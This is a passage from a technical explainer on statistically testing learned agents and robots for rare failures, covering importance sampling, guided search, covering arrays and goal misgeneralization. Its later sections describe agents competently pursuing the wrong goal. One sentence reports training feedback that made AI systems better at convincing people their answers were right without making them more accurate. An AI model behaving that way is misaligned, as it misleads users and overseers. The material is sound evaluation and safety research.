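To see why this works, let p_k be the probability that a run shows failure kind k. After n runs, the next run shows a new kind with probability

Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^n

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n runs is

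Σ n × p_k × (1 − p_k)^(n−1)

Dividing the second sum by n gives almost the same expression as the first. Each term differs only by a factor of 1 − p_k, which is close to 1 for a rare failure.

The estimate is rough when the count is small, and another 3,000 runs could easily produce one or five such causes instead of three. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures, since using narrower categories leaves more of them with only one example. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they grouped failing runs by behaviour. They compared test methods at every number of groups from 2 to 40 instead of choosing one number.

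When no run has failed, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic, so the zero-failure bound is the right figure. The Good-Turing estimate is also valid only for random runs, because a search that targets one kind of failure will distort the counts.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed how poorly random testing can work on a good agent. In one of their two test cases, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a randomly chosen starting pose, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The median agent of five failed once in every 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000. A tester who ran 3,000 random episodes would have seen no failure 97% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would have required about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training.

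In the other test case, an agent drove round racetracks that a program generated from 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The median driving agent failed once in 1,000 episodes.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to train a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from a starting condition. The finished humanoid agent failed so rarely that collecting enough examples of failure would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes, so they used failures by earlier versions of the agent, which they already had from training. They left out the very beginning of training, when the agents failed all the time. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could distinguish a weak agent's failures from a strong agent's.

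A network trained on the failures of weaker agents can rank starting conditions for the finished agent if the agents fail in related ways. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. An early agent that fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one provides examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. The network may be badly wrong about h for the finished agent, but this hardly matters, because the error changes every prediction by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking. If training removes the old failures and creates entirely different ones, the ranking is useless, a limit that Uesato and colleagues acknowledge.

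To search for failures, they drew 10,000 random starting poses for the humanoid, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Scoring a pose with the network takes far less compute than running an episode. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks each time.

| | Random search, episodes per failure | Guided search, episodes per failure | Reduction |
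|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, median agent | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid, median agent | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller. Random search on the humanoid took an expected 77 hours to find a failure. Guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor, so it was 61 times as fast counting both.

### Importance sampling

The search deliberately chose dangerous poses, so finding a failure in 33 episodes does not mean that the humanoid falls once in 33 episodes. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. The tester draws environments from a proposal distribution q(e) that makes risky ones more likely, then weights each result by g(e)/q(e), where g(e) is the generator's distribution. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

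An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. The expected contribution of one run is

Σ q(e) × [g(e) / q(e)] × p(e) = Σ g(e) × p(e) = G

The q(e) cancels, so the result is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every environment that the generator can produce and the agent can fail in.

The earlier robot fails only on wet floors in the dark, in one of ten such deliveries. Those deliveries make up half a percent of the generator's mix, so G is 0.0005. A test of 3,000 random runs would produce 1.5 contacts on average, and none at all 22% of the time. If the tester instead chooses wet, dark environments for half the runs, those 1,500 runs produce about 150 contacts. Each contact has a weight of 0.005/0.5, or 0.01, so together they count as 1.5 contacts in 3,000 runs. The estimate is again 0.0005, but its standard error is about 0.00004 instead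 of 0.0004.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate is most precise when q(e), the probability of testing in environment e, is proportional to g(e), the generator's probability of producing e, times the square root of the agent's failure probability in e. They approximated this by drawing environments from the generator and running each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every environment in which the agent could fail has a predicted risk above zero.

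The researchers measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of the true value, 95% of the time. The humanoid took 15,000 guided episodes or 510,000 random ones, and driving took 750 guided episodes or 11,000 random ones. These 34-fold and 14-fold savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to include every common way of failing. To establish the humanoid's true failure rate, the researchers ran 20 million random episodes, which an ordinary developer could not do.

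They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. With random testing, 36 never failed, so the tester could only pick one of those at random. Guided testing led to a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one test can still be misled. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates one kind of failure, so that the proposal produces it 10,000 times less often than the generator does. Almost every test will miss that kind of failure and give an estimate that is too low. Very occasionally, a test will include one such failure, with a weight of 10,000, and the estimate will be far too high.

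A standard protection, known as a defensive mixture, is to draw some of the environments from the generator without guidance. If a share λ of the runs is unguided, no weight can exceed 1/λ, so leaving a tenth of the runs unguided limits the weights to 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines this mixture with a learned model of where failures lie to bound the failure probability with high confidence, rather than only estimate it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture for Go2, a four-legged robot that failed in about 0.036% of simulated runs. At that rate, a tester needs about 2,800 random runs per failure on average, and 50 runs have less than a 2% chance of including one.

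Researchers now apply the same methods to language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), whose title refers to being right 99.999% of the time, reports that errors clustered in particular regions of the test settings. It describes a proposal distribution that shifts towards those regions over repeated rounds and is mixed with the original distribution. Uesato and colleagues had rejected that kind of method for the humanoid because it needs failures by the finished agent to start.

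*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the text that models produce. It argues that such tiny failure rates are worth measuring because, with a billion people running agents all the time, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often. It also warns that a proposal distribution can produce many more failures and still give a worthless estimate if it undersamples some of the likely ones.

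### Search-based testing

Many testers care more about finding failures to fix than about knowing the exact failure rate. Search-based testing uses the result of one test, or a prediction of that result, to choose the next test.

Tappler and colleagues tested trained agents in Super Mario Bros. by starting them in places that were dangerous but still survivable. To find these places, their program searched for a way through a level by trying actions and backing up whenever the character died. The researchers started the agents in the places just before the program had to back up and let them play for 40 steps. Every set of tests exposed unsafe behaviour in every agent. In the simplest set, the agent with the most available actions failed 38% of the time, and the agent with only two actions failed 10%. Tests that started slightly before or after the dangerous places found further failures.

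Those percentages measure how well the agent escapes from dangerous positions, and a developer can use them to see which dangers the agent needs to handle better. They are not failure rates in normal play, since the agent might rarely get into such positions by itself.

Other researchers built on the idea of learning from training failures. *FairTest* (2026) reports that INDAGO trains a predictor on the settings in which an agent failed and finds 50% more failures than earlier methods. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising test episodes.

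Such searches have little to guide them when the agent is good. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that many methods follow the agent's reward towards lower values. In a common exercise where an agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which successes were nearly failures. They instead have a person specify what makes the task hard, such as a high starting speed, then test those values first while keeping new tests far from earlier ones. This more than halved the testing needed compared with random tests. Spreading out the tests matters because agents sometimes pass a hard case and fail an easier one, as Li and colleagues also found with autopilots.

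Xu and colleagues went further and used the agent's training log to train a model that predicts whole episodes, including the agent's actions and how its surroundings respond. For each new environment, the model predicts several episodes and scores the risk of failure. The tester then uses the real simulator to run only the environments with the highest risk scores and check whether the agent fails. With 50 runs for each test, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 with a walking humanoid and 12.2 with a simulated car. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid.

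Repetition can inflate counts like these. In one driving search, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures per test were exact copies of failures in the training log. The search had started from those failures and kept returning to them, and almost all of the few new failures it found involved the same kind of behaviour. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures that were not in the log, unlike earlier studies.

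Their agents also failed far more often than the DeepMind humanoid. When the researchers tested the finished agents in environments from the training logs, the agents failed in between 1.4% and 12.8% of them. The results show that learned models are good at finding fairly common failures, but not how well this particular method would do at a rate of one failure in 110,000.

### When a search finds nothing

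Suppose the warehouse developer uses a guided search to choose 3,000 environments, and the robot passes them all. If the predictor guiding the search is good, this is much stronger evidence than 3,000 random passes, because the search concentrated on environments where failure was most likely. But a predictor trained on an early robot's collisions in the dark may not predict that reflections on a wet floor cause the finished robot to fail, and the search would then use its 3,000 runs on environments that don't expose this failure.

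Any runs drawn at random still give the developer a guarantee that does not depend on the predictor. If half of the 3,000 runs came straight from the generator, those 1,500 clean runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.002 at 95% confidence. If none did, and the search never tried some of the generator's environments, there is no such limit. Any failure found by the search would be proof that the failure exists, but finding none is mainly a test of the assumptions about where to look.

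If the generator supplies all the environments, random sampling and guided search can test only environments the generator can produce. Uesato and colleagues imposed this restriction deliberately, so that every failure they found could occur in the agent's test distribution. Their driving agent had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of its training tracks could occur in the test, and it had not failed on any of them, so replaying old failures did not help find new ones.

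Reweighting also cannot account for environments outside the generator's support. A tester who knows how often each situation occurs in real use can replace g(e) in the weights with the deployment frequency d(e), and so estimate the deployment rate directly. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects its guided tests to natural frequencies in this way. But weights apply only to the results of runs, so the estimate leaves out any environment that the generator cannot produce. It may be too low by as much as u, the share of real use outside the support.

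## Which combinations of conditions to test

Random sampling and guided search both leave partly to chance which conditions occur together. Combinatorial interaction testing avoids this for small groups of factors. The tester chooses environments so that every combination of levels of any t factors, where t is two or more, appears in at least one environment. For the warehouse robot, a test set built for t = 2 would pair a wet floor with every kind of lighting, every load and every level of the other factors on the developer's list.

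Pairwise testing requires fewer environments because each one contains many pairs of conditions. The robot's ten factors, with four levels each, form 45 pairs of factors and 720 pairs of levels. A single environment contains 45 of those 720 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen environments can contain them all. Testing every full combination would take 1,048,576 environments. But testing pairs is enough only if no failure requires three or more conditions to coincide.

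### How many conditions a failure needs

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) read 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions had to be present for each failure to occur. For example, a microwave oven failure that happens only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes would require two conditions.

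*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single condition was enough to cause 67% of the NASA failures, two or fewer were enough for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%. Other records looked similar. Testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws in a set of recalled medical devices, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of documented failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

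The way people write programs may explain why failures rarely depend on many conditions at once. The 2010 guide gives the example of code that checks whether pressure is below 10 and, if so, whether volume is above 300. A faulty line in the inner branch runs only when both are true. A failure that needed seven conditions would usually require seven nested checks, and programmers rarely nest them that deep.

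However, the share of faults caused by a single factor, a pair or a triple varies a lot between systems. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that across earlier studies, single factors account for 29% to 82% of faults, pairs for 6% to 47%, and triples for 2% to 19%. According to the 2010 guide, testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

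The records are also incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the other failures may well be the more complicated ones. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. A delivery robot depends heavily on such sequences, because every turn it has taken affects where it meets a worker.

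### Coverage and a small covering array

The usual measure of a set of tests is its t-way coverage:

t-way coverage = (valid combinations of t levels that appear in at least one test) / (all valid combinations of t levels)

A combination is valid if no rule excludes it. If there are k factors with v levels each and no rules, the denominator is C(k, t) × v^t, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. For pairs in the warehouse, this gives 45 × 16 = 720. Qin and colleagues compared this measure with the number of faults found by 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects, and concluded that it is a valid predictor of faults found in ordinary software.

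A covering array is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. For example, four of the warehouse factors with two levels each make 16 full combinations and 24 pairs of levels. The five tests below contain all 24 pairs and follow an array printed in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Lighting | Floor | Load | Camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
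| 1 | dark | wet | 20–30 kg | partly covered |
| 2 | bright | dry | none | partly covered |
| 3 | bright | dry | 20–30 kg | clean |
| 4 | bright | wet | none | clean |
| 5 | dark | dry | none | clean |

Lighting and floor, for example, are dark and wet in test 1, bright and dry in tests 2 and 3, bright and wet in test 4, and dark and dry in test 5. Every other pair of columns also contains all four combinations. Four tests would not be enough, because N tests can cover at most C(N − 1, N/2) two-level factors in this way, with N/2 rounded up. That gives three factors for four tests, four for five, and ten for six.

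The same five tests contain only 20 of the 32 triples, so their 3-way coverage is 62.5%. No test has an unloaded robot on a wet floor in the dark, so a robot that skids only in that situation would pass all five.

People also use "coverage" for a stricter measure. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013) call the share of combinations tested "total" coverage, and the share of factor groups whose combinations are all tested "simple" coverage. In their example, four tests of four two-level factors contain 19 of the 24 pairs of levels, so total coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs of factors have all their combinations tested, so simple coverage is 33%.

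### What 3,000 random environments contain

Suppose the warehouse generator chooses every level with probability 1/4, independently of the others. A particular combination of t levels then has a probability of 1/4^t in each environment, and the chance that it is absent from all 3,000 is

(1 − 1/4^t)^3000

Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives the expected number missing. The table compares the random environments with covering arrays from the 2010 guide, which lists the sizes that NIST's free test-generation tool produced for ten factors with four levels each. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where much of this research took place.)

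| Factors in each group | Combinations | Tests in the covering array | Coverage from equally many random tests | Expected number missing from 3,000 random environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 30 | 86% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 151 | 90% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 657 | 93% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 258,048 | at least 1,024 | not listed | about 13,800 |

The 3,000 environments almost certainly contain every pair and triple of conditions, and they have about a two-in-three chance of containing every four-way combination. They miss about 5% of the five-way combinations. Drawing more environments at random would fill that gap slowly, since it would take about 12,750 in total to bring the expected number of missing combinations below one.

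Total 5-way coverage is about 95%, but simple coverage is 0%. Each of the 252 groups of five factors lacks about 55 of its 1,024 combinations, so none is complete.

If levels are uniform and independent, a developer with 3,000 clean runs gains little by adding a covering array for pairs or triples of conditions. The array matters more when each test takes a lot of time or money. The 2010 guide found that random testing needed two to nearly five times as many tests as a covering array to reach full coverage.

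### Two rare levels

Generators often make some levels rare. Suppose this one produces a wet floor in 1% of environments and a partly covered lens in 1%, independently. Each level appears in about 30 of the 3,000 runs, so a developer who checks the levels one at a time sees nothing wrong. The two appear together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that no run contains both is

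0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74

Most such sets of 3,000 runs therefore never test the robot on a wet floor with a partly covered lens. The developer would need almost 30,000 random environments for a 95% chance of including this pair at least once, but could include it in a single environment by setting both levels on purpose.

A list of pairs sorted by how many runs contained them, rarest first, is more useful than the number of environments or a coverage percentage. The number of environments doesn't show this gap, and a coverage percentage barely shows it, because a set that lacks only this pair still contains 719 of the 720 pairs, or 99.9%.

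The conditions may also not be independent in the real building. Water from a leaking roof can wet the floor and splash the lens at the same time. If the two occur together in 1 delivery in 200, the pair is 50 times as common in deployment as in the generated environments. The ratio W in the earlier bound is then at least 50, even though the generator can produce the pair.

Tests designed by hand can have similar gaps. Kuhn and colleagues measured which combinations of values appeared in more than 7,000 tests of a spacecraft system with 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests to check normal operation and a variety of faults. For 18% of the pairs of variables, at least one combination of values never appeared. A developer can run the same measurement on an existing set of environments and add only the missing combinations. A related comparison shows which combinations occur in one data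 set but not in another.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Constraints, the rules that exclude impossible combinations, also change the coverage figure. A rule that keeps forklifts out of the narrowest aisles would leave 719 valid pairs instead of 720, and full coverage would mean testing all 719.

Constraints can also combine to exclude cases that nobody meant to exclude. Suppose one rule restricts forklifts to aisles over 3.5 metres wide, and another requires those aisles to be always bright. Together they rule out a forklift in the dark. If lights sometimes fail, the second rule is wrong, but the generator still never produces that case. Pairwise coverage can still reach 100%, because the excluded pair no longer counts as valid. Serra and colleagues describe how a program can derive all such implied constraints in advance. Someone who knows the building should read the resulting list,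 because nobody has had to justify these exclusions.

A tester also can't build an array and then just delete the invalid tests, because valid pairs may be lost with them. Suppose the robot's software refuses loads over 20 kg on a wet floor, which makes test 1 in the five-test array above invalid. Deleting it also removes five valid pairs that appear in no other test, such as "dark" with "wet". Two new tests would restore them. Both would be in the dark with a partly covered lens, one with a wet floor and no load, and the other with a dry floor and a heavy load.

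When every factor has two levels and no combinations are forbidden, the smallest array that covers every pair of levels is easy to construct. Serra and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Most tools therefore produce a set of tests that is small but perhaps not the smallest.

### The cost of the last few pairs

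Many of these tools build an array one test at a time, choosing each test to add as many new pairs as possible. Early tests consist almost entirely of new pairs, but the pairs left at the end don't fit together well, so later tests mostly repeat pairs that have already appeared. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two such tools on 100 randomly generated sets of factors and found that covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests.

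Their own program uses a fast tool for the easy part, then a slower, exact calculation to choose each remaining test. It also lets the tester require particular combinations, so the warehouse developer could include a wet floor with a partly covered lens. When the budget is too small for full coverage, listing required combinations is safer than stopping at 90% and letting the tool choose which pairs to drop.

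The smallest array isn't always the best at finding faults. In one comparison in the 2010 guide, arrays built to cover pairs detected slightly fewer failures than the same number of random tests. Kuhn and colleagues suggest this is because the random tests covered more of the larger combinations, including 50% of the four-way combinations, compared with 43% for the arrays. In simulation, a few redundant tests add almost no work and cover some larger combinations by chance. Keeping the number of tests small matters more when each one requires clearing a real aisle and wetting a real floor.

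### Why an array gives no failure rate

A tester who runs a 30-test covering array and sees no contact cannot use the zero-failure formula to claim a failure rate below 10%. The formula requires random draws from a known distribution, but the tests in a covering array are chosen to differ from one another. Importance weights can't correct for this, because they require the probability of drawing each test.

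The robot described earlier fails in one of ten deliveries on wet floors in the dark, and so in 0.05% of all deliveries. A given pair of levels appears about twice on average in a 30-test array, so the array has only about a 19% chance of exposing the fault. If one test does fail, the array's failure rate is 1 in 30, or about 67 times the true rate.

The chance of detection is low because testing each combination once assumes that it will fail every time or never. That is usually true of conventional software given the same inputs, but a robot may get past a worker nine times and hit them the tenth time because they stood half a metre further left. The tester can allow for this by running each row of the array with many seeds. Twenty seeds for each of the 151 rows would make 3,020 runs, with every triple in at least 20 of them. If one in ten deliveries with a particular triple fails, these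 runs would have at least an 88% chance of exposing the failure.

The developer should keep these array runs separate from the 3,000 random ones, which can be used to estimate the failure rate under the generator's mix of conditions. The array runs instead show that the robot met every listed combination of three conditions at least 20 times without contact.

### Whether learned systems fail in the same way

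The Kuhn studies covered only conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few explicit checks. A neural network has no such checks, and any part of its input can affect its output. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) listed whether failures in autonomous systems also involve only a few factors as an open research question.

The most detailed evidence so far is about models that answer questions about pictures. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four such models 1,500 questions. It altered the picture in five ways, such as blurring it or changing its brightness, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This made 40 single alterations and 400 pairs of one picture alteration and one wording alteration. The four models produced 2.6 million responses in all.

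Wan and Wang then tested joint changes on the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. The two Qwen models failed 29% and 26% of those questions under at least one joint change, but they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests. An average over all the tests would therefore make the models look almost perfect.

Such failures can be narrow. On one question, a Qwen model answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few character errors like those made by text-scanning software. With both changes it answered "Brown". Yet it had passed all 25 tests that combined the strongest version of a picture change with the strongest version of a wording change. Of the questions on which Qwen passed those 25 tests and the tests with a single change, 14% and 11% still produced a failure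 under some other combination. This is further evidence against testing only the hardest cases.

Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing joint tests, allowing 25 for each question, to see which tests find these failures fastest. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Method of choosing 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43 | 44 |
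| Covering array for pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models | 80 | 80 |

The arrays did better than chance but left over 40% of the vulnerable questions undetected. Wan and Wang treated each joint test as a combination of four factors: the kind of picture change, its strength, the kind of wording change, and its strength. With five kinds of each change, an array that covers every pair needs at least 25 tests. A 25-test array includes each pairing of kinds once, at one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. If a model fails a question only when blur at strength 1 is combined with wrong characters at strength 2, the array exposes the failure only if it contains that exact test.

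Counted this way, the failure needs four factors. The tester could instead treat each picture change at each strength as one level of a single factor, and do the same for the wording. The failure then needs only two factors, but covering all pairs takes all 400 tests. A claim that failures involve few factors therefore means little until someone has fixed the factors and levels. Counts also differ in accounts of real accidents. Kuhn counts a camera's failure to see a white truck against a bright sky as two factors, while NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, describing what appears to be the same crash, counts four by adding the truck's height and its angle to the car.

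Failures also clustered on particular questions, so the question acts as a hidden factor. About a fifth of the Qwen questions that passed every single-change test failed under two or more joint changes, around five times as many as if failures had been spread evenly. In the warehouse, the exact arrangement of shelves and people, which the seed determines, could have the same effect. A wet floor in the dark may be harmless in most layouts and dangerous in a few, which is another reason to run each combination with many seeds.

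The results don't measure how often single changes cause failures, because Wan and Wang deliberately excluded those questions. The percentages also may not carry over to larger models or to agents. The tested models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the test counted wrong answers, such as a misnamed colour, rather than unsafe acts. An agent that takes many actions may recover from one mistake or make it worse. Random error is unlikely to explain the failures, though, because about 90% recurred when the researchers ran them again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests turned into failures.

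Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *TestifAI*. They tested five systems that classify images or text, using changes such as blur, zoom and typing errors, to see whether results with one or two changes could predict accuracy with three or four. If the changes acted independently, multiplying the results for single changes would predict the combined accuracy. A system that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers right under three separate changes would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right under all three. Because real changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a simple model on the results for single changes and pairs.

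The method's predictions for larger combinations had an overall error below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested system than testing every combination. So most of the effect of three or four changes on average accuracy can be predicted from pairs. This is weak support for a safety claim, because the robot's tolerated contact rate is 0.1% and an error of several percentage points would be far larger. Arif and colleagues also say that their estimates may be wrong when an effect appears only with three or more changes, and they recommend running some of the larger combinations to check.

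The two sets of results are compatible because average accuracy can follow a smooth pattern that shows up when conditions are tested in pairs, while rare failures depend on details those tests miss. In M3-Test, a predictor that labeled every joint test of the selected Qwen questions a pass would have been more than 99% accurate and found none of the failures.

Tests of driving software provide some evidence for covering arrays. NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which arrays covering all triples found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random and search-based testing missed some types in some experiments. NIST also applies the six-factor limit to autonomous systems and recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations. For the warehouse robot, seven-way coverage would take at least 4^7, or 16,384, tests. That many simulated runs may be feasible,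 but the recommendation is based largely on failures in conventional programs, and a seven-way array would usually include each seven-way combination only once or a few times.

A developer with past results can often choose larger combinations that find failures with fewer tests. One test order in M3-Test was learned from the failures of three other models on different pictures. It found 80% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, against 81% for an order learned from the tested model's own failures. With 10 tests per question, it found about 70%, against about 30% for strongest-first. Collecting those past results from scratch would have taken more than 300,000 model calls, so the method mainly suits developers who already have them. The warehouse developer has the contacts of earlier robots and could use them to pick which four-way and five-way combinations to add after covering all triples.

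## Finding regularities in the generator that hide wrong behaviour

A covering array combines only the factors on the developer's list, and everything else in a generated environment follows rules that somebody wrote into the program. Suppose the warehouse generator paints a yellow crossing on the floor wherever it puts a worker in the robot's path, because its designer copied a site with good floor markings. A robot that stops at yellow crossings and ignores people would then pass every test, just like one that stops for people, even after three million environments. The robot that ignores people will hit the first person who steps into its path where there is no crossing.

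The coverage figures don't reveal this problem because floor paint isn't one of the ten factors, just as they don't reveal the problem with the workers' upright posture. Tests can miss a fault because the workers' posture never changes, or because the crossing always appears with a worker in the robot's path.

### Wrong aims and lost skills

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it in terms of two rewards. The developer trains an agent on a reward R, then runs it in out-of-distribution environments, where it earns little of R but still acts competently, as if it were maximising some other reward R′. The two rewards favoured much the same behaviour in training, so a high score on R did not show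 which of them the agent had learned to pursue.

An "aim" here is a description of behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat an agent as having a goal if it acts in a way that achieves that goal well, whatever happens inside it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could still do the intended task in the new conditions after a little extra training or prompting. Otherwise they count it as a loss of skill.

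One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and in training it often had a partner that knew the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle, kept collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Nobody had designed this agent to fail, and it could observe the penalties as they arrived.

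Goal misgeneralization also differs from giving an agent the wrong reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report gives the example of feedback that made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct, but the training environments don't distinguish it from other goals.

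Langosco and colleagues applied their definition to a 20-by-20 grid by comparing how likely a path would be from an agent heading for some square with how likely it would be from fixed reflexes. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 7%. The method becomes impractical in larger environments, where nobody can list all the possible goals.

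### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places it could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

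The score alone can make wrong behaviour look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from being better at staying alive.

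Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. When this share was 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end than when no coins were moved. Larger shares reduced this behaviour further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many. Agents trained with the coin always at the right end typically ran past coins placed elsewhere. They scored almost the same when the researchers made the coin invisible. But agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

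The 100 million levels differed in their platforms, gaps and enemies, but that variety didn't help because every level had the coin in the same place relative to the end. More seeds from the same generator add variety only in the features it already varies.

A second experiment used mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the trained agent kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and steadily enlarged it. Performance improved, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, whereas a little variation had been enough in CoinRun.

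The third experiment, keys and chests, had no perfect regularity. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

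A language model can make a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an answer. It handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a pointless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. The rule "ask before answering" fitted all ten examples because each included at least one question.

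Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to produce the failure, as did Langosco and colleagues. The cases show that the failure can happen, but they give little idea of how often it happens in systems that weren't designed to produce it.

### Searching for levels that separate two aims

If 2% of training levels can correct an agent's aim, a developer would like a program to find such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to do this. Their search looks for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own:

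regret of an agent in level e = best achievable score in e − the agent's score in e

An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin lies off its path. The search can therefore find levels where the two aims lead to different behaviour, without anyone describing the wrong aim in advance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first proved that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong aim. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels that separate the right aim from the wrong one. An agent with the wrong aim can score perfectly on all the other levels, and it loses at most 1 on each separating level, so its average score is within α of the best possible. Training that stops once the average is within ε of the best may therefore stop at that agent if α is no larger than ε.

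Minimax regret training optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. Its goal is an agent whose highest regret in any level is as small as possible. An agent that plays every level perfectly has zero regret, so the smallest possible worst case is zero. If training comes within ε of that value, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average in any mix of those levels, however rare the separating levels were in the original mix.

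The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level and that the search can reach every possible level. If no setting of the warehouse program produces a worker without a crossing, neither this search nor any other guided search can find one.

In practice, two programs approximate the search. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the training generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps up to 4,096 of the highest-regret levels for training. ACCEL also makes random edits, such as moving a wall, to levels the agent has trained on, and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret.

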